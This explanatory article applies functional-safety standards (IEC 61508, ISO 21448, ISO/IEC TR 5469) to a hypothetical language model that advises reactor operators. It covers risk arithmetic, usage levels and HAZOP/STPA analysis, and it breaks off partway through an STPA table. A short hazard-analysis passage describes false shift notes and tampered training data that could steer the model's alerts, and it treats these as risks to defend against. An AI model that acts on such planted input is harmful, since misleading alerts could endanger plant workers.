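# Applying functional-safety standards (IEC 61508 and ISO 21448) to machine-learning advisory software

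## What functional safety asks and what advisory software does

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. Unlike a guard rail, a pressure switch that cuts off a heater protects people only if it works when needed. Functional-safety standards give engineers a common way to decide how reliable such a switch must be and what evidence is needed to show it. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for industry. ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is for road vehicles and deals instead with equipment that causes harm while working exactly as built.

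Engineers who use these standards mostly have in mind equipment that acts by itself, for example by closing a valve or applying a brake. Advisory software only informs or recommends, while a person decides and acts. Some advisory software now contains learned components, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Both features make the standards harder to apply.

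### Risk and protection

In an imaginary chemical reactor, the reaction gives off heat, and a jacket of cooling water carries it away. If the cooling fails, temperature and pressure rise, and the vessel may burst. The hazard is the potential source of harm, here the hot contents under pressure. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity, so a burst that would kill two people is a smaller risk if it is expected once in a million years than if it is expected once in a century. Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on their society's values. Somebody has to state that level, which is never zero.

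Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vessel would burst once in 100 years without protection, and that the tolerable frequency is once in 100,000 years. Protection must then cut the frequency by a factor of 1,000. A mechanical relief valve that fails one time in ten cuts it by a factor of 10. An automatic trip, a separate circuit that stops the feed of chemicals when the pressure reaches a fixed limit, cuts it by a factor of 100 if it fails one time in a hundred. Together they cut it by a factor of 1,000, provided that no common cause can disable both.

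The trip performs a safety function, which is meant to reach or keep a safe state with respect to one specific hazardous event. Its safety integrity level (SIL) is the band of reliability the function needs, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. The level applies to the whole function, from the pressure sensor through the logic to the valve that stops the feed. A trip can therefore fall short of SIL 2 even with a sensor sold as suitable for SIL 2, if the valve is too unreliable.

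A trip can fail in two ways. In a random hardware failure, a part wears out. For example, a relay's contacts may weld together after some years, so that the circuit no longer opens. No one can predict which relay will fail next, but records from thousands of relays give a failure rate, and a second relay in series makes the trip much less likely to fail. A systematic failure has a fixed cause in design, training or procedure. If an engineer enters the pressure limit in the wrong unit, the trip will act too late every time the pressure rises, and so will every other trip with the same setting. Adding a duplicate does not help, because it has the same mistake. Nearly all software failures are systematic, including those of trained models. If the training data held no example of a blocked vent line, every copy of the model has the same gap.

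### IEC 61508 and its lifecycle

IEC 61508 applies to safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable electronic parts in any industry. A major aim from the start was to give committees in particular industries a common base for their own standards. IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), the collected IEC 61511 series, covers protective instrument systems in the process industry, and a chemical plant would normally follow it. Machinery has IEC 62061, and cars have ISO 26262. Engineers can apply IEC 61508 directly in industries that have no standard of their own.

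The standard covers a safety system from first idea to scrapping. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of Part 1 of the third edition, sets out the phases in order. After an initial concept, the team defines the scope, which for the reactor might be the vessel, its feed and cooling lines, and the control room. The team then analyzes hazards and risks, and must consider malicious acts as well as accidents. The analysis leads to overall safety requirements, such as stopping the feed before the pressure reaches the vessel's limit. In the allocation phase, the team divides the necessary risk reduction between the electronic safety systems and other measures, such as the relief valve. IEC provides a risk-based framework and example techniques for choosing a SIL, but leaves the choice of method and the SIL for each function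 to people who know the application.

Before building the system, the team also plans how to install, validate, operate and maintain it. Realisation then follows Part 2 of the standard for hardware and Part 3 for software. After installation, validation tests whether the system meets the overall safety requirements. The system then enters years of operation, maintenance and repair. Modification is a separate phase because a change, such as retraining a model, can undo what validation established. Engineers verify the output of each phase, and assessors and auditors with a set minimum degree of independence check the work.

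Engineers can estimate how often relays fail, but IEC concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The draft nevertheless permits a developer who has met all of its requirements to claim that the safety function achieves its numerical target. For software, following the right procedure therefore largely replaces measuring the failure rate. This is reasonable as long as the procedure prevents the mistakes that matter. IEC bases its requirements against systematic faults on judgement and practical experience in industry, and for software most of that experience comes from programs that people wrote and could inspect line by line. A good part of the difficulty with a trained model is determining whether procedure can still substitute for measurement.

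### Harm without a fault

A car's camera-based automatic emergency brake can miss a pedestrian even when nothing in the car needs repair. At dusk, for example, the software may not recognise a person in a dark coat who steps out in front of a dark hedge, even though the lens is clean, the chip computes correctly and the program runs as written.

Cases like this are the reason for ISO 21448. For cars, ISO 26262 defines functional safety narrowly, as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) explains that a system that must perceive its surroundings can behave dangerously even without the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. Its introduction gives three sorts of cause: the function may fail to perceive the environment correctly, it may lack robustness when sensor inputs or outside conditions vary, or its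 decision-making may produce behaviour that people did not expect. ISO adds that these factors are particularly relevant to machine learning. In *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, the safety engineer Riccardo Mariani (2023) lists the standard's annex on machine learning among the few documents then available on safety and AI.

Two terms from ISO 21448 are useful well beyond cars. A functional insufficiency is a weakness of specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing is broken, such as the camera software's poor recognition of dark shapes. A triggering condition is a feature of a scenario that turns that weakness into hazardous behaviour, such as dusk and a dark hedge. Much of the work under the standard is looking for such pairs. Developers specify the function, identify its hazards, search for insufficiencies and triggers, and change or restrict the function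 where the risk is too high. They then test it in the hazardous scenarios they know and estimate the remaining risk from those they do not. To do this, they divide scenarios into four areas. After release they keep monitoring the function in use, a duty that ISO added in the 2022 edition.

The two standards' vocabularies overlap. If a model misses a dangerous pressure rise because its training data contained nothing similar, an engineer working to IEC 61508 would call that a systematic failure, and one working to ISO 21448 would call it a functional insufficiency. IEC 61508 also addresses bad specifications, but ISO 21448 adds an organised search for circumstances that nobody thought to specify. This search suits learned components well because they rarely have a complete specification.

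ISO 21448 covers only functions of series-production road vehicles, other than mopeds, in which safety depends on situational awareness from complex sensors and algorithms. It does not apply to a chemical plant, so a plant engineer who borrows its method cannot claim conformity with the standard.

### Where the documents stand

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Its Part 3 applies, in IEC's words, to "any software forming part of a safety-related system", so trained software is not exempt. IEC circulated a draft of the third edition for vote in February 2025, and voting on the final text of Parts 1, 2 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026. After the vote, IEC still listed the new edition as in development, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

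IEC (2026) confirms in its list of changes that the new edition's scope will mention artificial intelligence. The 2025 draft sorts AI software into classes according to how far known safety methods can be applied to it. For the middle class, an engineer must meet additional requirements from a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft carries a warning on its cover against using it for reference, so the published wording could differ.

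TS 22440 is unfinished. Its predecessor, TR 5469, is a technical report that became available in January 2024 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, 2024). A technical report gives information and guidance but sets no requirements to conform to. BSI, the British standards body, argues for going further because the general functional-safety standards do not comprehensively address AI in safety-critical systems, which makes the technology hard for industries to adopt. TS 22440 will have three parts. Part 1, the requirements, entered the work programme in May 2024, according to ISO/IEC. DIN, the German standards body, still lists it and Part 2, the guidance, as projects in its *Artificial intelligence* entry. Part 3, the worked examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. The third edition of IEC 61508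 may well appear before TS 22440, on which it relies to cover much of machine learning.

ISO 21448 is also under revision. The 2022 edition remains valid, but ISO began studying a working draft of the second edition on 3 July 2026. The scope posted for the new edition repeats the old one, so nothing in it suggests that the standard will extend beyond road vehicles. ISO (2024) has issued a separate specification for AI in cars, ISO/PAS 8800, which includes guidance on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems. None of these documents is an equivalent specification for process plants.

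### How a trained model produces an alert

A trained classifier takes in a fixed set of measurements, such as the last ten minutes of pressure, temperature and cooling flow, and combines them into a score using weights learned from past examples. If the score passes a threshold, the screen shows a message that an engineer wrote in advance. The classifier can therefore make only two kinds of error, missed alerts and false alerts, and a tester with enough labelled examples can count both.

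A generative language model composes the message itself. The software turns the input, including sensor values written out as text, into a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end. The probabilities depend on training on very large amounts of text, and no step in this procedure checks the finished message against the state of the plant. A tester can therefore no longer just count two kinds of error, because the alert may name the wrong valve, cite a reading that no sensor gave, or leave out an essential fact. The software also often picks tokens partly at random, in which case the same readings can produce different alerts.

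Both kinds of model depend on their training data. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the identical Indian edition of TR 5469, warns that as more ordinary cases accumulate in the training data, a model can drift away from rare but real behaviour. This is a problem for any alerting system, including one meant to detect dangerous pressure rises, which are rare in a well-run plant.

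### The control-room example

In this hypothetical example, a language model advises the operators of the reactor described above. It runs on a computer in the control room and receives sensor trends, the log of conventional alarms, and the notes that operators type at the end of each shift. It has no connection to any valve or pump, and its only output is text on the operator's screen.

One night the reactor pressure rises from its normal 8 bar to 9. Cooling flow has dropped slightly, but not enough to set off an alarm, and the previous shift left a note about work on a cooling-water valve. The model writes an alert that reports the rising pressure, suggests that someone left the valve partly closed, and recommends that the operator reduce the feed and have a colleague check the valve. A plant might want such a model because no single alarm could have combined these facts. The operator reads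 the alert and acts on it, with or without checking the instruments first.

The automatic trip backs up both of them. It has its own pressure sensor and a fixed limit of 12 bar, takes no input from the model, and stops the feed whether or not anyone has read the alert. If the trip and the relief valve together provide the full factor of 1,000, the plant meets its target without the model, as long as bad advice does not cause more pressure rises than the analysis assumed. If the designer accepts a less reliable trip because the operator will have had a warning, the plant relies on the model to meet its target.

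## When advice counts as a safety function

Under IEC 61508, software is safety-related if someone claims that it reduces risk, or if its failure can create a hazard. This applies whether a relay or a person carries out the last step, so software that only warns an operator to close a valve can still be safety-related.

### Claimed benefit and possible harm

TR 5469 repeats the formal definition of a safety-related system from Part 4 of IEC 61508. Such a system is a "designated system" that carries out the safety functions needed to reach or keep a safe state, and its designers rely on it, alone or with other measures, for the necessary safety integrity. "Designated" implies that somebody has to decide that the system is safety-related and record that decision. For the reactor, the team does this in the allocation phase. If the team assigns a share of the risk reduction to the alert, the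 alert becomes part of a safety-related system, along with everything it needs to be effective: the sensors, the computer, the screen and the operator.

*What Is A Safety-Related System In The Context Of IEC 61508?*, from the automation company Omron, reproduces a plainer explanation from IEC. A safety-related system comprises the hardware, software and human elements needed to carry out a safety function whose failure would significantly increase the risk to people or the environment. An engineer can apply this by asking whether a missing or incorrect alert would raise the risk significantly above the level the analysis assumed.

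Advice can count as a safety function even when nobody has claimed any safety benefit for it. Suppose the model tells the operator to close a cooling valve that should stay open. The operator complies, and the pressure rises. The plant did not rely on the model for protection, but the model's failure started the event. Labeling the software "for information only" does not rule this out, because risk assessment, according to TR 5469, covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. An operator who stops watching the pressure trend after six months of good alerts is an example of foreseeable misuse.

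The scope of the current edition of IEC 61508 Part 3, from 2010, already counts human-computer interface functions as safety-related software when they form part of a safety-related system. An earlier article in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, which followed a 1993 draft of the standard, listed poor interface design among the sources of systematic faults. The 2025 draft of Part 3 keeps the interface functions, and its introduction mentions humans as part of the system.

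The draft gives less guidance on human operators. In Part 1, IEC notes that "a person can form part of a safety-related system", but adds that the document does not consider the related human-factor requirements in detail. The operator is thus part of the system, but the designer must look elsewhere for ways to make the operator reliable. According to another note in the draft, engineers can apply the standard to part of a safety function, but it provides no final SIL statement for that part. A supplier who sold a language model as "SIL 1" would therefore be making a claim that only the whole chain, including the operator, can support.

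### Sharing out the risk reduction

In the reactor example, the same alert can be essential in one plant and optional in another. Suppose, with new invented numbers, that the pressure rises dangerously once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year, and that the tolerable frequency of a burst is once in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 times a year. Each dangerous rise is a demand, an occasion when a safety function is needed. Assume every such rise bursts the vessel unless something stops it. The trip has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01, meaning it fails on one demand in a hundred.

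With the trip alone, the vessel bursts 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, ten times too often. A relief valve that fails one time in ten brings the figure down to 0.0001, which meets the target, and the alert has nothing left to contribute. Now suppose that the designer cannot count on the relief valve, perhaps because the reacting mixture could block it. A factor of 10 is missing. If the designer assigns it to the alert, the alert and the operator together may fail at most once in ten demands:

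0.1 demands a year × 0.01 (trip fails) × 0.1 (alert and operator fail) = 0.0001 bursts a year.

The allowance of one failure in ten covers the whole chain. A sensor may give the model a wrong reading, the model may produce no message or identify the wrong valve, and the operator may read the message too late or decide not to act. If operator failures take up half of the allowance, only half remains for the model and the equipment. Showing that the chain meets the figure is a separate problem.

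The multiplication also assumes that the alert and the trip fail independently. The trip has its own pressure sensor, but if the operator reduces the feed with the same valve that the trip closes, a stuck valve makes both fail. The designer would then have counted the valve twice and underestimated the frequency.

The alert falls within the standard even though its target of one failure in ten demands is just short of SIL 1, which covers PFDs from 0.01 up to but not including 0.1 for functions that are rarely needed. IEC's draft scope excludes a system that needs less than SIL 1 only if that system can meet the tolerable risk on its own. The alert can't, because without the trip the vessel would burst 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year, which is 100 times the tolerable rate. The plant therefore needs both the alert and the trip.

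It is less clear what the designer must do when a function's target is slightly weaker than SIL 1. Part 3 grades its software techniques by systematic capability, a measure from 1 to 4 of the confidence that developers have kept systematic failures out, and the scale has no grade for such a function. The cautious course is to apply the requirements of the lowest grade, because a small error in the assumed demand rate would push the target into SIL 1.

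Similar arithmetic shows why an alert with no assigned share can still matter. Suppose the relief valve is back in place, and the trip and the valve together just meet the target. If bad advice then causes one extra pressure rise every ten years, demands double to 0.2 a year and bursts double to 0.0002 a year, twice the tolerable frequency. Good alerts may well offset this by preventing demands. If early warnings let the operator stop half of the original rises before they become dangerous, only 0.05 demands a year remain, and bad advice could add another 0.05 without leaving the plant worse off. But a designer who relies on this offset is claiming a risk reduction for the model, and has to support it with evidence like any other claim.

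### The usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts such cases on two scales, in a classification scheme that ISO and IEC call an example. The usage level, from A1 to D, describes how directly the AI affects a safety function. The AI technology class, from I to III, describes how far known safety methods apply to the AI, a classification that the draft third edition of IEC 61508 also uses.

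At levels A1 and A2, the AI runs inside the safety-related system. The AI allows automated decisions about what the system does at A1 but not at A2, where the example is AI used for diagnostics. At levels B1 and B2, developers use AI only while building the system, and the same distinction applies to the function they produce. A model that helps work out the trip's decision rule before installation would be at B1. Neither B level fits a model that writes alerts while the plant is running.

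Level C is for AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. ISO and IEC also include AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and "whose failure is not critical to the level of acceptable risk". Their example of level C is a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. Level D is for AI that is outside the safety function and has no effect on it, because designers have sufficiently separated the two and controlled the AI's behaviour.

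Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing functional-safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For class III, existing standards are not enough and no known methods achieve that reduction.

A trained model can be class I if engineers can understand and verify what it has learned. For example, a learning algorithm might produce the rule that operators should worry when pressure rises and cooling flow falls below a certain value. Engineers can read this rule, check it against what they know of the reactor, and treat it as class I. They cannot do this with a large neural network, because its learned parameters are too complex to understand and verify. One product can also contain components of different classes. TR 5469 gives the example of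 a neural network that runs on C++ libraries. The libraries can be class I, while the deep-learning model is more likely class II or III.

A language model that writes alerts therefore has no fixed class. Its designer must first decide which properties the alerts need. For example, every reading in the text may have to come from a real sensor, and a message may have to appear whenever the pressure is rising dangerously. The model is in class II if known methods can ensure those properties, and in class III if they cannot. The table shows the consequences of each combination.

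| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system; automated decisions possible | Existing safety concepts | Existing concepts plus requirements suited to the level | No sufficient methods known |
| A2 | In the safety-related system; no automated decisions | Existing safety concepts | Existing concepts plus requirements suited to the level | No sufficient methods known |
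| B1 | Development only; resulting function can make automated decisions | Existing safety concepts | Existing concepts plus requirements suited to the level | No sufficient methods known |
| B2 | Development only; resulting function cannot | Existing safety concepts | Existing concepts plus requirements suited to the level | No sufficient methods known |
| C | Outside the safety function; indirect effect | Existing safety concepts | Existing concepts plus requirements suited to the level | No sufficient methods known |
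| D | Outside the safety function; no effect | Existing safety concepts | Existing safety concepts | Existing safety concepts |

Training must end before the AI goes into use at every level except D, where the AI can keep learning during operation. A supplier who wanted the reactor's model to learn from each night's shift notes would have to retrain it offline and release a new version.

André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of the German accident insurers' research institute for occupational safety, criticised both scales while the report was still a draft. In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, published by KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards, they objected that the usage levels ignore the actual risk from the whole system. An alert that protects one person from a scald can have the same level as one that protects a town from a toxic cloud.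 The objection is fair, but it matters less when the scheme is used with IEC 61508, where the SIL reflects the risk.

Their objection to the classes is harder to answer. A technology's class depends on how well it fits functional-safety standards, not on its own features, and those standards had not dealt with AI. An unchanged model can therefore move from class III to class II because somebody has published a new method. Steimers and Bömer thought the draft's chapter on the properties of AI, such as its transparency and degree of automation, would be a better basis. A note in the published version lists those factors as highly relevant to the classification, but ISO and IEC still define the classes by the available methods.

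### Four versions of the reactor alert

In the first version, the model provides the sole alarm. The plant has no conventional pressure alarm and no usable relief valve, and it relies on the factor of 10 from the alert and the operator to meet its target. This places the model inside a safety-related system, at level A. The model cannot move a valve, which seems to favour level A2. But it alone determines whether an alert appears, and the operator has no chance to overrule it when it fails to raise one. For missed alerts, it therefore behaves much like an automated decision-maker, which is a reasonable argument for A1. ISO and IEC allow for judgement here, noting that the evaluation of a diagnostic function can change with how critical it is to safety. If the model is in class III, neither level offers a known route to sufficient risk reduction.

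When the same model serves as an extra alarm, a conventional alarm, the trip and the relief valve meet the target without it. The model warns the operator at 9 bar and the operator reduces the feed, which lowers the demand rate on the trip at 12 bar. The sole alarm had the same physical effect, but the extra alarm is at level C because the target does not depend on that reduction in demands. If the designer later accepts a less reliable trip and relies on the extra alarm to meet the target, the model moves from level C to level A, even though its code has not changed.

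Read literally, the table is surprisingly strict about the extra alarm, because it offers no sufficient methods for a class III model at level C, even if the model's failure would leave the plant within its target. This seems too strict if the designer can show from outside the model that bad advice cannot create more demands than the trip and relief valve can handle. The calculation of burst frequency does not depend on the technology class. The designer is free to make that argument because the table is an example in a technical report and sets no requirement. But the designer does have to make it, since level C alone does not prove that the model is harmless.

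The third version explains an existing alarm. A conventional alarm sounds at 9 bar, the plant relies on the operator to respond, and the model adds a paragraph about the likely cause. TR 5469 describes a similar case, a simulation that shows a human supervisor the possible outcomes of different decisions, and places it at level C or D. Level C fits the explanation if a wrong explanation cannot stop the operator from responding properly to the alarm. But if the text attributes the high reading to a faulty sensor and recommends waiting, the operator may do nothing while the pressure climbs. The safety function then fails even though the alarm worked and the model played no part in triggering it, so the model is effectively part of the function. Level C would be much easier to defend if the procedure required the operator to reduce the feed before reading the explanation.

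ISO and IEC also warn that human oversight does not always reduce risk enough and can add risks. They describe a driver who takes over from an automated car because he does not know the road is icy and cannot see why the car is going so slowly. The reactor's operator could make the opposite mistake by trusting an explanation that sounds more certain than the readings justify.

Finally, the model might write a note inside a sandbox, a closed environment from which a program cannot reach other software. ISO and IEC give a sandbox as an example of the separation that justifies level D. It would stop the model from changing the trip's settings or overloading its processor, but this is not enough for generated text, because the operator could still read the note. If the note appears on the control-room screen during a pressure rise, it influences the reactor through the operator, and the correct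 level is C or higher. The note belongs at level D only if nobody uses it while running the plant, for example if engineers read it at a meeting the following week and don't base plant decisions on it without checking it.

### Information for end users

This scheme has a limited scope. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes three steps for reducing risk, in order of priority: make the design inherently safe, add guards and protective devices, and provide "information for end users". Functional safety belongs to the second step. TR 5469 concentrates on that step and provides no methodology for AI used in the other two.

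An alert is hard to place in this sequence. The trip is clearly a protective device, and a printed warning that the vessel is under pressure is clearly information. The alert also gives information, but it responds to the plant's current state and prompts an action that may prevent a burst. A supplier could call it information and conclude that the scheme does not apply, while a safety assessor could call it part of a protective system with a human element and insist that it meet every requirement for level A.

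The assessor has the better case whenever the plant relies on the alert. A safety function is defined by what it is intended to achieve, and ISO and IEC explicitly include non-technical measures in functional safety. It would also be odd if a designer could avoid all the requirements for an automatic shutdown by replacing its last step with an on-screen message. The supplier's reading is more plausible for alerts that the plant does not rely on, but the restriction leaves their designers with little help. The scheme can put such an alert at level C, yet TR 5469 gives a designer who regards it as information no method for showing that the wording is clear, complete and unlikely to mislead.

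The planned successor may not close this gap. DIN's listed scope for TS 22440-1 covers AI within a safety-related function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI used to design, develop and verify safety-related functions. It does not list information for users as a separate subject. The reactor's extra alarm could come under the second category, because the trip is a conventional function that guards against the model's mistakes. However, that approach limits the damage from a bad message and does not improve the message itself.

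### What the draft third edition covers

When Steimers and Bömer wrote, the revision of IEC 61508 made no provision for AI. By 2025 the committee had added the technology classes to the scope. In the draft of Part 1, the standard applies to class I without further conditions and to class II together with TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note that engineers can apply the SIL concept to the hardware that runs software of any class. A team could therefore set a SIL-related hardware target for the computer running a class III language model, but this would not make the model's text any more trustworthy.

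Part 3, the software part, instead lists classes I, II and III as software to which it applies, and attaches no condition to class II or III. Notes refer to TR 5469 and the TS 22440 series for details. Taken alone, Part 3 would cover a class III model that Part 1 leaves out.

Part 1 probably prevails, because Part 3 applies only to software in systems within the scope of Parts 1 and 2. The difference may also be a drafting mistake, since the documents were evidently not fully aligned. The two parts give different clause numbers for the definitions of the three classes. IEC placed those definitions in Part 4, but in the draft's contents list, one of the numbers cited in Part 1 belongs to an unrelated term about checking software tools.

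IEC's public summaries of the final text do not settle the question. IEC confirms that Part 1 mentions AI but does not give the wording. Its list of changes for Part 3 includes regression testing and support tools but not AI. Anyone who wants to use a class III model therefore needs to check the scope clauses of both parts in the published edition.

Even the more generous wording would make little difference for such a model. IEC states in the foreword to the draft of Part 3 that all requirements on AI only refer to external guidance. For class III, that guidance leads back to TR 5469, where ISO and IEC report that no known methods achieve sufficient risk reduction. A designer who wants to use a language model as the reactor's only alarm would therefore have to show that it belongs in class II and, under the draft's terms, would need to use TS 22440 to do so.

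## Hazard analysis of a learned alerting function

A usage level describes how directly a model affects safety. Hazard and risk analysis, which follows concept and scope in the IEC 61508 lifecycle, identifies what can go wrong with a particular alert. Harm may come from a missing alert or a misleading one. Both were already concerns in the standard's 1993 draft, which, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia, was meant to prevent control failures that lead to danger and alarm failures that leave operators without information they can quickly understand.

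### What the two standards require

*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* reproduces the main clause from the current edition of Part 1. The team must determine the hazards of the equipment under control (here the vessel with its feed and cooling) and its control system for "all reasonably foreseeable circumstances", including faults, foreseeable misuse, and malicious or unauthorised action. It must also cover all relevant human factors and give particular attention to abnormal or infrequent modes of operation.

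For the reactor, infrequent modes include start-up, cleaning, and running with one cooling pump out for repair. The model's training data probably contains few examples of them. An operator might misuse the software by taking a blank screen as proof that all is well. For malicious action, the team has to consider the shift notes, because the model uses them as evidence and anyone who can type a note can influence the next alert. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* also lists three ways an intruder can affect safety: causing a hazard, making one more frequent, or stopping a safety function from working. A false note could cause a hazard by prompting advice to increase the feed, or stop a safety function from working by leading the model to treat a pressure sensor as faulty.

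The draft third edition of IEC 61508 extends the analysis of malicious action to all relevant lifecycle phases. For a learned component, that would reasonably include tampering with the training data before the model reaches the plant.

A note to the same clause in the current edition concerns whether a safety function could create a new hazard when it activates, either on a real demand or by mistake. If a false alert makes the operator cut the feed, the mixture may cool until it barely reacts. When the feed resumes, unreacted chemicals build up in the vessel and can later react all at once. This hazard is easy to overlook because reducing the feed seems harmless.

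The final draft of the first edition (IEC, 1997) then required the team to determine the sequences of events that could lead to each hazardous event, and their likelihood and consequences, by qualitative or quantitative methods. The team also had to record its assumptions, including the estimated demand rates and any credit for human intervention, and maintain the analysis until the plant was decommissioned. Omron's *In What Ways Do I Need To Consider The Impact Of Human Activities...?* reproduces more specific guidance about people. Designers of protection systems need to identify and quantify human errors that can place a demand on the system, and consider that operators may fail to respond effectively to alarms.

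Hazard analysis will matter even more under the third edition. IEC states that the edition's requirements on AI, human factors and security are limited to hazard and risk analysis, with references to outside guidance for the rest. Hazard analysis is therefore the main stage in Part 1 where a team must consider how an AI adviser and its operator might behave.

ISO 21448 adds the search for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and also covers foreseeable misuse. Suppose the reactor's model tends to attribute faults to whatever equipment is named in the latest shift note. This functional insufficiency does no harm on most nights. The triggering condition is a night when the note concerns a cooling valve but the cooling pump is failing. The alert then sends a colleague to the valve while the pump gets worse. If the operator has also stopped checking the pump's own display, that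 misuse makes this outcome more likely. IEC 61508 requires the team to foresee this situation, but ISO 21448 gives the team a better way to look for it.

### Why a list of component failures is not enough

Many engineers would begin with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). They list the components, identify how each can fail, and trace the effect of each failure on the system. In the control room, a pressure sensor can stick at its last reading, the computer can stop, or the screen can go dark. Each of these failures has a recognisable cause and often a known rate. The engineers can add a second sensor or a signal that shows the computer is still running.

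The method works less well for an alert that names the wrong valve. As with the car camera that missed a pedestrian at dusk, no component has failed, so the error doesn't fit easily into a list of component failures. An engineer can add the entry "model output wrong", but this covers thousands of different messages with different effects and doesn't identify which plant conditions produce them.

FMEA is more useful when engineers apply it to the steps of a procedure than to components. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes several examples from medicine, although none involves a language model. Kisling and colleagues assessed the procedures for deploying a tool that outlines organs and plans radiation treatment. Adding automated quality checks to the workflow lowered the average and highest risk scores compared with manual checks alone. Nealon and colleagues identified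 errors in the use of automated planning tools, then reduced the risks by changing the software interface, quality checks and user training. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 also includes a section on process FMEA for the offline training of AI.

These examples show that FMEA can catch a wrong output if the team treats the output as a step that can go wrong. The team still has to think of the particular error, and for that it needs a method that starts from what the alert or the operator should do rather than from broken parts.

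### Deviations from the intended alert

Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) originated in the chemical industry, so a plant's engineers probably know it already. Its premise is that danger arises when something departs from the design intention. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) contrasts HAZOP with methods based on failure modes. A HAZOP team asks what happens if a pressure or flow differs from what the designer intended, whether or not any part is broken.

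*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes the first steps of such an analysis for systems with learned components. The analysis team divides the system into nodes, each representing a function, and maps the flows of data and control between them. To find possible deviations, it combines the relevant attributes of each node with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "as well as" and "other than". The team discards meaningless combinations and considers the possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards for each remaining deviation.

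For the reactor, the node is the function that turns plant data into an alert. Its design intention might be that the operator promptly receives one message with the right location, severity and action whenever the pressure is rising dangerously. The attributes are then the alert's presence, timing, number and content, and the table applies guide words to them.

| Guide word | Deviation | Example at the reactor | Possible consequence |
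|---|---|---|---|
| No | Alert absent | Pressure climbs from 8 to 11 bar and no message appears | The operator does nothing and the trip must act |
| Late | Alert late | The message appears at 11.5 bar | The operator has no time to reduce the feed |
| More | False alert | The model warns of danger during a normal start-up | The operator cuts the feed needlessly or starts to ignore alerts |
| Other than | Wrong place | The message names the feed pump instead of the cooling valve | A colleague checks the wrong equipment |
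| Less | Wrong severity | The message describes a fast rise as minor | The operator finishes another task first |
| As well as | Invented detail | The message cites a second sensor that does not exist | The operator trusts a diagnosis that nothing confirms |
| Reverse | Harmful recommendation | The message recommends closing a cooling valve that should stay open | The advice itself makes the pressure rise |
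| As well as | True alert lost among others | A correct message arrives together with thirty minor ones | The operator reads it too late |

The model could produce every message in the table without a fault. The team therefore looks for an insufficiency and a trigger behind each deviation, as it would under ISO 21448. For a late alert, the insufficiency could be that the model receives only ten-minute averages, and the trigger would be a rise that takes three minutes. The remedy might be to change the input rather than retrain the model.

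Differences in consequence also affect the risk calculation. If an alert is absent, late or lost, the operator misses a chance to stop a pressure rise that has already begun. A harmful recommendation can start a rise that would not otherwise have happened, as can a false alert through the cold-vessel hazard. An invented detail can have either effect, depending on how the operator responds to it.

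*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* warns that HAZOP results become questionable if the study boundary is too wide or vague, or if the team uses too many or too few guide words. The results also depend heavily on the analyst's ability and on how well the team works together. Another weakness is that the number of combinations grows quickly. Six attributes and seven guide words give 42 deviations for a single node, and covering ten modes of operation raises that to 420.

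This problem is worse for generated text, because a paragraph can differ from the intended one in countless ways, while a pressure can be too high or too low. The guide word "other than" covers all these differences in principle but doesn't help a team identify them. A team can reduce the problem by limiting the alert to a few fields, such as location, severity and action, each with a fixed list of permitted values. It could then work through almost every possible deviation, but the plant would lose some of the flexibility that made a language model attractive.

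### The alert as feedback

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes it as a chain from losses to hazards, to unsafe control actions, to the constraints that prevent them. STPA is meant for harm that arises among parts that each work as designed, as is the case with the reactor's model.

The team first states the losses it wants to prevent, such as death or injury from a burst vessel. It then names the hazards, which are states of the plant that could lead to those losses, such as pressure approaching the vessel's limit or unreacted chemicals building up in a cold vessel. Next, the team draws the control structure. The operator is a controller who adjusts the feed and the cooling. Gauges and conventional alarms give the operator feedback from the plant, and the language model adds another channel. The model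 controls nothing directly, but it shapes the understanding of the plant on which the operator acts.

The team then asks when each control action would be unsafe. The usual scheme has four types of unsafe control action, and the table shows them for one example, reducing the feed.

| Type | Unsafe control action | How an alert could lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The operator leaves the feed unchanged while pressure rises towards 12 bar | The alert attributes the reading to a faulty sensor |
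| Provided | The operator cuts the feed during a normal run and the mixture cools too far | The alert warns of a rise that is not happening |
| Too early or too late | The operator reduces the feed only after a colleague has inspected the valve | The alert correctly suspects the valve but does not say which step comes first |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The operator restores the feed before the cooling has recovered | The alert correctly reports normal pressure but leaves out the cooling flow |

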